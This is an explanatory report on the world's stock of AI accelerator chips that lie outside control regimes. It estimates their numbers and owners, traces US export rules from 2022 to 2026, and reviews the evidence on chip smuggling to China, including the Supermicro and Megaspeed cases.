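# AI chips already outside control and the limit they set on nonproliferation

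## What the existing stock of AI chips is and why it limits new rules

AI chips, also called accelerators, are processors built for training and running AI models in data centres, such as Nvidia's H100 and Google's TPU. Training a leading model takes thousands of them working together for weeks or months, and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all the advanced ones, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). This makes chips an obvious thing to control. Thousands of servers, with the power and cooling they need, are also hard to move or run unseen, whereas anyone can copy a trained model onto a disk. The United States has restricted chip exports to China since October 2022. Several groups of researchers have drafted international agreements that would go much further and impose a worldwide ban on training models above a certain size.

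Controls on production and sale govern who may make new chips, who may buy them and where sellers may ship them. But a forbidden project can use older chips if it has enough of them, and the world already has a lot. In January 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, put the computing power of the world's AI chips at more than that of 15 million H100s. Even if a new agreement worked perfectly from its first day and inspectors followed every chip out of every factory, anyone holding older chips beyond the inspectors' reach could still use them. Production controls can keep this capacity from growing but can't reduce it, so it sets a minimum on the computing power that remains available for forbidden uses under any new regime.

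### Why a shrinking share does not help

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) presents an early version of this argument as part of a proposal for verifying compliance with agreed rules on large-scale training. Each chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would log the chip's activity, inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and a directory would record who owns each one. However, Shavit noted that many chips already sold lacked the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to retrofit or even find them. Together with less efficient consumer hardware, those chips put an "implicit lower bound" on the smallest training run that the system could reliably detect.

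*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that "risk derives from the absolute number of unmonitored chips", not from their share of the world total. The paper, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China halt the development of AI that far exceeds human ability. On this view, the old stock still matters even though the world makes more computing power every year. If a government hides 10,000 chips when they are 1% of the world's stock, they may be only 0.01% some years later, but those that haven't broken down can still train whatever they could train before.

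*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the enforcement of any chip-based agreement into three jobs: keeping monitored facilities from cheating, steering new chips into monitored facilities, and finding the chips that already exist elsewhere. Controlling where new chips go does not help find the existing ones. If those unmonitored chips together exceed the agreement's limit, their owner can break the agreement without buying any more.

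This argument is limited, however, because a training run needs chips that exchange data quickly, so 10,000 chips scattered across hundreds of basements are much less useful than 10,000 in one building. A project can use only the chips its owner can gather, connect and power without discovery, which could be far fewer than the total outside control. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that, under an agreement, inspectors would very probably know of the large clusters, while violators might keep small secret ones.

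Chips under inspection can leave it if the state that hosts them expels the inspectors. Scher and colleagues concede that leaving chips in existence shortens what arms-control specialists call breakout time, the interval between an open violation and its result. If the world instead scrapped its AI chips and the industry that makes them, they think a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild. They accept the shorter warning so that today's AI services can keep running.

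### Operations, thresholds and H100-equivalents

Whether a given stock of chips is a threat depends on the size of the training run that a regime wants to prevent. The size of a run is measured by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) spent on training, where each FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. The speed of a chip is measured in FLOP *per second* (FLOP/s). The two units are easy to mix up, but they differ in the same way as kilometres and kilometres per hour.

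A training threshold is the amount of computation, measured in FLOP, above which an agreement forbids or monitors a training run. Scher and colleagues would forbid new runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. They put the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, at roughly 4 × 10^24, so their ban would forbid new runs of a size already reached. Other proposals would allow much larger runs. Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposals that name a threshold for an outright ban, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

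That spread greatly affects the floor. An H100 performs at most 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format. That is about 8.5 × 10^19 FLOP per day, so a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 11,700 chip-days. A thousand H100s could finish it in 12 days at full speed, or in a little over three weeks at half speed, which is closer to what real training achieves. The same chips would need 32 years at full speed to reach a threshold of 10^27 FLOP. A hidden cluster that would defeat the strictest proposal could therefore be almost irrelevant to the loosest. There are reasons for a strict threshold, since nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous and Scher and colleagues prefer to err on the low side. But it makes the leftover stock a much bigger problem.

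AI chips differ widely in speed, so the number of chips is a poor measure of their total computing power. Researchers usually count in H100-equivalents (H100e) instead. *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from Epoch AI, calculates a chip's H100e by dividing its peak 8-bit operations per second by an H100's. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. Scher and colleagues use 16-bit operations, but the choice rarely changes the result much because most chips run about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16.

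An H100e figure is a figure about specifications on paper, and it leaves out several things that decide what a chip can do in practice:

- Memory. A model has to fit into the memory of the chips that run it, and data has to move in and out fast enough to keep the arithmetic units busy. Scher and colleagues therefore limit the total memory of an unmonitored cluster as well as its speed.
- Networking. Chips that wait for each other's results do no work, and H100e counts them as if they never waited. Epoch AI began publishing a separate index in November 2026 that adds memory and communication between chips. By that index, the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown nearly twice as much in a year as its 8-bit computing power, according to the organisation's overview page, *AI chips*.
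- Software. Chinese developers have preferred Nvidia's chips to domestic ones partly because the software around them is more mature, according to CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from a Washington think tank. Of 22 notable models developed exclusively in China for which the hardware is public, only two used Chinese chips. (Speed and supply also played a part, so software can't take all the credit.)

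So H100e is good for adding up a world total but fairly poor for judging a particular cluster. For a training run, a thousand H100e of mixed second-hand cards is not equivalent to a thousand H100e of well-connected Nvidia servers.

### Three ways for a chip to be outside control

The phrase "chips outside control" covers at least three situations, and a measure that works well in one can be useless in another.

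Some chips are in known locations in states that take no part in the regime. For example, Huawei, the Chinese technology company, runs an AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, and Epoch AI has published an estimate of its computing capacity. Checking the location of those chips would add nothing because it is already public, but an outside regime has no permission to go in and inspect them. Scher and colleagues suggest offering reluctant states security and access to AI infrastructure, then imposing sanctions, and in extreme cases acting to disrupt a dangerous project. A single state's signature could bring most such chips under inspection at once.

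Smuggled chips are ones that a seller shipped to a declared buyer and somebody then diverted to a forbidden one. CNAS describes traders who work through shell companies abroad and relabel shipments of servers as tea or toys. Estimates of the total number of smuggled chips vary widely. CNAS proposes remedies suited to this chain of sellers and middlemen: stricter checks on customers, a duty to notify the government when a chip changes hands, rewards for whistleblowers, more intelligence work, and software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China. Most of these measures hinder future diversions. The location software could also show which chips have gone missing and which exporter sold them, but it can't recover them.

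Other chips were made and sold, but no public record shows who holds them. Much of this is probably innocent. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the holders as a mix of smaller companies and unknowns, and a company that bought three servers without announcing it is not hiding anything. Such owners need a way to register their chips. Shavit's directory, which would tie each chip's unique number to an owner and follow it through resale or destruction, would resolve most of these cases. Searches and intelligence work make sense for the chips that still have no known owner after honest owners have registered.

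One chip can be in all three situations. For example, an H100 smuggled to an unrecorded warehouse in China also has no traced owner and is in a state that may never join a nonproliferation agreement. Adding separate estimates for each situation would count that chip three times.

Which chips count as "outside control" depends on who is doing the controlling, so the term doesn't only mean chips in China. Chips in American data centres are not a problem under US export rules, but they are the ones Chinese inspectors would worry about under an agreement between the US and China. Scher and colleagues expect each side to assume that the other is hiding chips.

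### US export rules from 2022 to 2026

Whether a chip in China counts as smuggled depends on its model and when it arrived, because the US government has changed the rules several times.

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, announced the first broad restrictions on China's ability to buy or make high-end chips (*Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2022). Nvidia kept selling versions made for the Chinese market until the government tightened the rules in October 2023. A new set of China-specific chips was legal to export from about February 2024 to April 2025, according to Epoch AI's reconstruction of Nvidia's sales.

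The best known of these was the H20. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20 to China, NBC Miami reported, and the company announced a charge of about $5.5 billion. Nellis and Freifeld report in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that the restriction also covered AMD's MI308 and equivalent chips.

The policy then swung back. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the H200, a considerably stronger chip. BIS put this into effect on 15 January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials had until then presumed that they would refuse a licence for such exports to China. Now they judge applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips case by case. The conditions include testing by an independent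 laboratory in the United States, screening of remote users, and a cap: shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of the volume shipped to US customers. For stronger chips the presumption of refusal remains. (A rule of November 2026 added licences for some remote use.)

None of these rules ordered the return of a chip that had already arrived. H20s delivered to China in 2024 stayed there when the licence requirement came in. An H200 smuggled into China in November 2025 is the same machine as one that arrived under licence in 2026. The difference matters to an exporter but not for an agreement on training, because both chips add to the stock outside its control unless China joins.

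### Obsolescence and collection after the fact

There are two serious replies to the floor argument. One is that the problem will go away with time, because chips wear out and those that keep working fall behind newer generations, which deliver more computation per dollar and per watt. Shavit thought that old chips might gradually become less important with Moore's Law, the long-running trend towards more transistors on a chip.

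However, a chip lowers the floor when it breaks, not when it merely becomes slow compared with newer chips. Obsolescence helps if the worry is that a rival will overtake the leading developers, because the rival's old hardware counts for less each year, but it helps much less if the worry is that somebody will reach a fixed level of dangerous capability. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach any given level, so an old chip can become *more* dangerous even as it becomes less competitive. An agreement that halted large training runs would also hold the frontier still, which would remove much of what makes old chips obsolete. Owners still seem to find old chips useful. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (2026) reports that Nvidia executives said in February 2026 that much of the company's six-year-old Ampere generation was sold out in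 the cloud.

The other reply is that governments can bring existing chips under control after they reach an agreement. Most owners are companies that keep accounts and pay electricity bills, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that most existing capacity would enter a regime through declarations when states join. They add that if the regime also tracks all new production, no new chips will join the hidden stock, so the search for hidden chips has to succeed only once.

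Scher and colleagues share the aim but doubt that voluntary declarations would be enough, since some owners will refuse and the willing ones won't trust each other. Technical fixes have the same problem, because an owner can keep a chip out of the system by declining to update its firmware. The remaining option is physical search, which Koopmanschap and Barten judge to be the part of enforcement most likely to fail as the threshold falls, because a smaller forbidden run fits into a smaller building, which is harder to distinguish from other buildings.

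## Sales and ownership records: how many chips exist and who holds them

Anyone searching for hidden chips needs to know roughly how many there are. Chip makers rarely publish the number they have sold, so outside researchers mostly estimate it from financial figures. Epoch AI has made the most detailed public estimate, and other researchers have based their own counts on it.

### From revenue to chips

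Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power by Epoch AI's estimate, and the company reports its revenue every quarter. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales database turns that revenue into chips in four steps:

1. Start with Nvidia's revenue from data-centre computing. This excludes gaming cards and networking equipment, but a few per cent of it is software and cloud rental.
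2. Split the revenue among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia's executives have told investors.
3. Divide each model's revenue by an average price, which has to come from press reports and analysts because Nvidia seldom publishes prices.
4. Convert the number of chips into H100e.

The quarter from February to April 2025 is a convenient example because Nvidia disclosed most of the split. It sold $4.6 billion of H20s, the chip it made for China, and this was about 13% of its computing revenue, which must therefore have been about $35 billion. Nearly 70% came from Blackwell, its newest generation at the time. That leaves about 17% for the H100 and H200, which belong to the older Hopper generation. Using the middle of each price range and ignoring the software, the calculation goes like this:

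| Chip | Revenue | Average price | Chips | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | $24.5 billion | $37,000 | 660,000 | 2.5 | 1,650,000 |
| H100 and H200 | $5.9 billion | $25,600 | 230,000 | 1 | 230,000 |
| H20 | $4.6 billion | $11,400 | 400,000 | 0.15 | 60,000 |
| All | $35 billion | | 1,290,000 | | 1,940,000 |

H20s were nearly a third of the chips but only 3% of the computing power, so the choice between counting chips and counting H100-equivalents (H100e) matters a great deal.

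Prices are the most uncertain input. Nvidia sold about 740,000 Blackwells that quarter if they cost $33,000 on average, but only about 580,000 if they cost $42,000. The full model therefore draws prices and other inputs at random from their plausible ranges, repeats the calculation many times, and reports the median with a 90% interval. For most of these intervals, the upper end is about twice the lower end.

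The one good check on the Nvidia figures is chief executive Jensen Huang's disclosure that the company had shipped 4 million Hoppers and 3 million Blackwells outside China by October 2025. (His slide said 6 million Blackwells because it counted the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately.) The model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The Blackwell estimate, which is 15% low, is a better test of the model than the Hopper estimate, which was adjusted after a correction. Epoch AI's *Changelog* for January 2026 describes a bug that had made some prices too high. Fixing it pushed the Hopper count above Huang's number, and the researchers then raised their price assumptions, which brought the count back almost to where it had been.

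Other makers disclose less. Google designs its TPUs but buys them through Broadcom, an American chip company. Epoch AI estimates how much Google paid Broadcom (about $12 billion in 2025), then estimates the price of a TPU from the cost of its parts and Broadcom's likely profit margin. Epoch AI has no revenue model for Huawei, so it combines other analysts' estimates.

Epoch AI originally estimated from the size of Amazon's data centres that there were about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, but Amazon announced in February 2026 that the number was 1.4 million. Epoch AI also revised its TPU estimates. New assumptions about which TPU models Google had bought raised the estimated total computing power by 36%, while the estimated number of chips rose by only 5%. These are decent estimates of a very large total, but an error of a million chips is quite possible.

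### The world total

Epoch AI now estimates that cumulative sales reached about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, with more than 10 million sold that year. The January 2026 total of more than 15 million H100e is therefore out of date.

Epoch AI's often-quoted growth rate of 3.3 times a year is for the whole stock since 2022. A newer figure, from October 2026, is for the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, which has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT. The newer rate is a better guide to the present, although Epoch AI notes that some of the recent slowing may be a lull between chip generations. By July 2026, Nvidia had not booked any sales of its next generation, Rubin.

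Either way, the stock will have more than doubled during 2026. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship 23 million H100e in the year. It estimates that Broadcom shipped about 1 million H100e of TPUs in the second quarter and about 2 million in the third. Adding these to the 20 million gives more than 45 million H100e by the end of December.

Several kinds of chip are missing from the total:

- Chips from smaller makers. Meta and Microsoft have their own designs, Intel sells a line called Gaudi, and start-ups such as Cerebras sell specialised chips. Epoch AI thinks that all of these together are probably less than 10% of the world's AI computing power.
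- Older chips. The data begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the rest.
- Gaming cards, some of which are useful for small-scale AI work.

These omissions hardly matter for studying the industry's growth, but they matter more for finding hidden clusters, because 10% of 20 million H100e is still 2 million H100e.

In the other direction, Epoch AI's total overcounts working chips because it includes every chip sold since 2022, even those that have since broken or been scrapped. Epoch AI expects the effect to be small because the last two years of sales make up most of the stock.

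### Who owns them

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, known as hyperscalers because of the size of their data centres, own over 70% of the world's AI computing power. Google alone has the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips (H100e), a quarter of the total, mostly in TPUs. Chinese companies have just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips.

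Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership data again estimates chip numbers from revenue, not by tracking individual chips. Nvidia regularly tells investors that its biggest cloud customers account for around half of its data-centre sales. The researchers divide that half among the companies using analysts' estimates, check the result against the companies' capital spending, and assume that a company that accounts for 20% of the revenue got about 20% of the chips (slightly more, because hyperscalers get a discount). They assign TPUs to Google and Trainium chips to Amazon.

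A few owners publish enough for a more direct estimate. According to its disclosures, CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, added 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts of capacity in 2024, or about 1.5 kilowatts per chip. It kept reporting its power capacity in 2025, so the researchers could use this ratio to estimate how many chips it added that year, allowing for the higher power consumption of newer models. They estimate that CoreWeave had about 850,000 H100e by the end of 2025, including chips not yet installed.

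Koopmanschap and Barten use this ownership data to ask how many chips could be hidden. They report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owns them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, they attribute 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners.

The paper gives these figures in "chips", but the unit must be H100 equivalents (H100e). China bought about 1.5 million H20s, so its total can't be only 1.12 million chips. The figure fits well in H100e, because Epoch AI's median for China's official Nvidia purchases is 400,000 H100e and its sales data give Huawei about 710,000 for 2024 and 2025, which add up to 1.11 million. The ownership database that the paper cites, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, also measures capacity in H100e. The problem is mostly one of labelling, but it means that the figures don't show how many physical chips inspectors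 would have to find. A million H100e could be 400,000 Blackwells or more than 6 million H20s.

Koopmanschap and Barten then suggest that further work could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, "leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for". They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest possible hidden cluster. They don't show a calculation, and elsewhere in the paper they put the number of chips without a known owner at hundreds of thousands to millions.

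Suppose that the Chinese chips count as traced, even though the data assign them to a country and not to particular companies. To get down to the guess of a million, somebody would then have to find the owners of about 2.4 million of the other 3.36 million H100e, or 70%. That seems achievable for a government that can demand records. Epoch AI thinks that smaller AI cloud companies may own most of this 3.36 million. Another large category, which probably overlaps with the first, is what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", meaning projects supported by governments outside the United States. These made up 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, and the company says the customers are mainly in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK. Epoch AI knows of no comprehensive breakdown, though it does have a figure for Tesla, which disclosed 120,000 H100e, under 4% of the group.

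So a million is a plausible guess, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. Some of the untraced chips were probably smuggled to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled there through 2025. The guess also describes an earlier stock of chips, which has since more than doubled. If the "other" owners still hold the same share, they now have over 7 million H100e. Their share may have risen, since Nvidia said that customers other than the hyperscalers led its growth in the quarter ending January 2026.

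The guess is even weaker as an upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster, because known owners can also hide chips. It is possible to know that a company owns 500,000 H100e without knowing which buildings they are in. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had identified the facilities housing only about 15% of the world total, although it was looking only for the largest ones. The bound holds only if every traced owner, and every government with influence over one, declares all its chips.

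### China's lawful and home-made chips

China is the most important case of a state that could have a large stock without breaking anybody's rules. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis from a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, adds up the chips model by model, using Epoch AI's data for most of the imports and for Huawei. Its figures for lawful imports and domestic production come to about 1.37 million H100e:

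| Source | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia A100 and A800 | 319,000 | 101,000 |
| AMD | 36,000 | 22,000 |
| Huawei Ascend | 1,250,000 | 701,000 |
| Other Chinese makers | 1,195,000 | 204,000 |

This is higher than the 1.12 million in the ownership data, mainly because that count omits the other Chinese makers, the largest of which is probably Alibaba's chip company T-Head. ChinaTalk is most confident about the lawful imports, with a 90% range of 395,000 to 570,000 H100e. Its range for Chinese-made chips is wider, at 560,000 to 1.1 million, partly because their true specifications are uncertain.

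The H20 row probably understates how useful those chips are. Nvidia cut the H20's arithmetic speed to comply with US rules but gave it very fast memory. Running a finished model depends heavily on memory, and ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than an H100 for that purpose. The low H100e figure is more accurate for large training runs.

Sales of the H200 could change these numbers quickly. The chip has about as much computing power as an H100, so fewer than 225,000 of them would match the combined computing power of all the H20s that China ever bought. Nvidia received licences to export the H200 to China but had shipped none by the end of January 2026, according to Epoch AI. In April, Nvidia was still preparing to ship them. ChinaTalk left the pending orders out of its total because they seemed to be stuck in "regulatory limbo".

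ChinaTalk's headline figure for China is much larger, at 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Besides smuggled chips, it includes about a million H100e that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, many of them in Southeast Asia. These rented chips differ from the ones in the table because a government that joins an agreement can inspect data centres in its own territory or cut off their foreign customers, whatever China does.

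ChinaTalk estimates that there are about 1.8 million H100e inside China, or 9% of a world total of 20 million, counting the smuggled chips but not the rented ones. Epoch AI found a similar share using customs records, a fairly different kind of evidence, together with data on domestic production. It estimated in October 2026 that about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 had ended up in China and 72% in the United States.

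### Huawei's production

Huawei's Ascend chips make up about half of China's legal stock of AI chips. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected that Huawei would make about 805,000 and the brokerage Bernstein projected 700,000, while the US Commerce Department said 200,000. Epoch AI suspects that the Commerce Department's figure covers only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain, and its own estimate is 800,000. Nvidia sold about 4.5 million chips in the same year.

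Many of these Chinese chips contain foreign parts. Analysts who took apart the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025, found logic dies (the silicon that does the arithmetic) from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of both in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's report on the company. Tighter controls on these parts would have left fewer Ascend chips in China today.

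Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026 with a combined 880,000 H100e, less than 4% of Nvidia's output. The main obstacle is the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that leading AI chips rely on. Half of Huawei's chips will use a slower type that Chinese factories can supply in quantity. Another 430,000 depend on Huawei's old stockpile and on memory smuggled in 2025, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out during 2026. If Huawei then had to rely only on Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

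Huawei's output is therefore far below Nvidia's, but it still matters if, as Scher and colleagues argue, the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. Huawei is adding 880,000 H100e in 2026, almost as much as ChinaTalk's count of all the AI chips Chinese companies had made before then. Even 1% of Nvidia's 2026 output would be 230,000 H100e, about the same as all of China's H20s.

Even without smuggling, all of this stock is outside the control of a regime led by the United States. Such a regime can at most slow the stock's growth by keeping memory and manufacturing equipment out of China.

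### After the first sale

Sales accounts are good evidence that a chip exists and fairly good evidence of who first bought it, but much weaker evidence of who holds it later or where. Nvidia records revenue when it delivers a chip to its immediate customer. Epoch AI's *FAQ* notes that this customer is often a company that assembles servers, not the one that will run them. If the eventual owner resells the chip or moves it to another country, Nvidia's accounts don't change.

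The same is true when a chip fails or its owner throws it away. For example, CoreWeave had 17,000 mostly older chips at the end of 2022. To estimate the company's later purchases, Epoch AI had to assume that CoreWeave retired roughly half of those chips in 2023.

Even an accurate list of owners would not show who is using the chips. OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), but it rented nearly all of that hardware from cloud companies.

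Inspectors could still use sales totals to check whether states had declared all their chips. If makers had sold 20 million H100e and the declarations added up to 17 million, inspectors would know that 3 million had broken, been scrapped or gone missing. But public estimates are too rough for this. Epoch AI's Blackwell count and Huang's disclosure differ by about 460,000 chips, or more than a million H100e. That gap, for one generation from one maker, is already as large as the million that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to stay unaccounted for. A regime would need the makers' shipping records, preferably with serial numbers.

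## Court cases and market reports: how many chips were smuggled to China

Chip makers' accounts don't distinguish chips that are later smuggled into China from other sales. Evidence of the smuggling comes from prosecutors, customs data and reporters who talked to sellers in China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses this evidence to estimate that smugglers brought chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

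The median estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing power and about a third of China's, roughly what the American company xAI had at the time. At the top of the range, China would have got more computing power from smugglers than from lawful imports and its own factories combined. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered China, not those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Epoch AI estimates the number of chips smuggled to China in two ways, since each smuggled chip must both leave the lawful trade and find a buyer in China. The diversion route starts from known cases of chips leaving the lawful trade, and the resale route starts from the number of sellers in China and how much each one sells.

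### The diversion route

Epoch AI collected public allegations about diversion in 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts that are known to have failed. The list is very lopsided:

| Case | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Aperia | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Li Ming | 5,600 | 5,600 |
| Eight smaller cases | 13,000 | 13,000 |
| Epoch AI's total | 157,000 | 282,000 |

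(The rows are rounded, so they don't add up exactly.) Supermicro and Megaspeed account for almost 90% of the computing power. The quality of the evidence varies a lot by case. One of the smaller entries, 1,776 H100s sold by a company called Hao Global, comes from a plea deal. Another, an order for 2,400 chips, comes from a broker who calls himself William.

The total of 282,000 H100e is neither a minimum nor a maximum. Some allegations may be false, and some chips may have left the lawful trade without reaching China. On the other hand, nobody has reported the cases that nobody noticed. Epoch AI makes three corrections:

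1. For the two big cases, it varies how much reached China: between half and all of the Supermicro servers, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips.
2. It assumes that about 80% of what the allegations describe is accurate.
3. It divides the result by the share of all smuggling that has come to light.

A rough version of the calculation shows how much depends on the last step. Taking the middle of each range leaves 106,000 H100e for Supermicro, 55,000 for Megaspeed and 30,000 for the rest, or 191,000 in all. Multiplying by 80% gives 153,000. The estimated total is then:

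| Share of smuggling detected | Total smuggled (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 |
| 24.5% | 620,000 |
| 60% | 260,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's full simulation, which draws each input from a range instead of using midpoints, gives a median of 530,000 for this route and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of that spread comes from uncertainty about the detection rate.

The report's main text gives the simulation's detection rates as 10% to 80%, with a median of 25%, but a footnote gives 10% to 60%, with a median of 24.5%. The footnote is probably right. Modellers often set the median of such a range at its geometric mean, the square root of the two ends multiplied together, which is 24.5% for the footnote's range and 28% for the main text's. The discrepancy mainly affects the low end of the estimate and would change its median by only about an eighth.

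A bigger problem is that nobody has measured the detection rate. Epoch AI bases its guess partly on tax evasion, where authorities detect about 25%, and corporate fraud, where they detect about 33%. It expects a higher rate for chip smuggling than for some other illicit trades, such as drug smuggling, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also uncover earlier shipments.

Applying one rate to every case may overstate the total. If the known cases are a quarter of all smuggling, the unknown ones add up to more than four times the Supermicro case as corrected above. That would require several more schemes of that size or an enormous number of small ones. Large schemes are presumably easier to notice, so the known cases may include most of them. But a scheme can stay out of the news long after officials notice it. In the Supermicro case, US officials had put a hold on shipments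 to the buyer long before prosecutors made the allegations public.

### The Supermicro case

Supermicro is an American company that builds Nvidia's chips into servers. On 19 March 2026 the US Department of Justice unsealed an indictment against its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw and two other people connected to the company, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun, according to *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD. Prosecutors allege that the three conspired to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. Supermicro is not a defendant.

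The $2.5 billion is the value of the servers that went to the company in Southeast Asia, and prosecutors have not said how much of it reached China. They give a figure only for April and May 2025, when they say $510 million worth arrived. With Epoch AI's assumed mix of chips, that is about 29,000 H100e, a fifth of the figure in its table. For the rest, prosecutors argue that the company could not have stored or used so many servers, and that brokers sent most of them on to China. This is why the simulation uses at least half of the $2.5 billion.

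Sun pleaded guilty in a Manhattan court on 8 October 2026 (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). The four counts include conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods out of the United States (China Economic Review, 2026, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty (Fortune, 2026). The court postponed his trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer revealed that a grand jury had subpoenaed the company. The subpoena might matter for his defence (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*).

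There is now a confession that the conspiracy existed, which is much stronger evidence than an allegation. The confession does not establish how many servers reached China, and the charges against Liaw remain unproven.

### The Megaspeed case

The evidence against Megaspeed is weaker. The company is registered in Singapore and rents out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, since its founding in 2023. The figures come from Malaysian and Indonesian customs data, and more than half of the chips were Blackwells, according to Thairath Online. When Nvidia catalogued the hardware at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000 chips. The 50,000 chips in Epoch AI's table are the difference between the reported imports and Nvidia's count.

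Those 50,000 chips may have gone to China, or they could have been in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia hadn't counted. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia says it found no evidence of diversion, according to Tom's Hardware. This is not very reassuring, because its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that "there's no evidence of any AI chip diversion" anywhere, according to CyberScoop, and American prosecutors have since charged several people with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips.

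The US government began investigating in 2024. By its account, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own list of companies not to sell to in June 2025, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). The Commerce Department did not add Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, the US trade blacklist, until 23 November 2026, when it cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the rule does not state that any diversion took place. The November reports describe investigations of the company but no criminal charges against it.

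Two inquiries could clear up what happened to the chips. Malaysia's trade ministry is working with customs officials to find out whether Megaspeed's local subsidiary sent any of its chips to other countries, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026). Megaspeed has also hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). (A census paid for by the company is obviously less convincing than one by the government.)

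Whether the missing chips went to China has a large effect on the estimate for the whole country. In the rough calculation above, with a detection rate of 24.5%, the total is about 440,000 H100e if none of them did and about 810,000 if all of them did. The difference is larger than the 111,000 H100e that are missing because the calculation assumes the whole trade is about four times as large as the known cases.

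### The resale route

Selling export-controlled chips is legal in China, so sellers can advertise and reporters can count them. In July 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported finding more than 70 distributors and speaking to 25 of them. A month later the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops and spoke to 11. One seller said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000.

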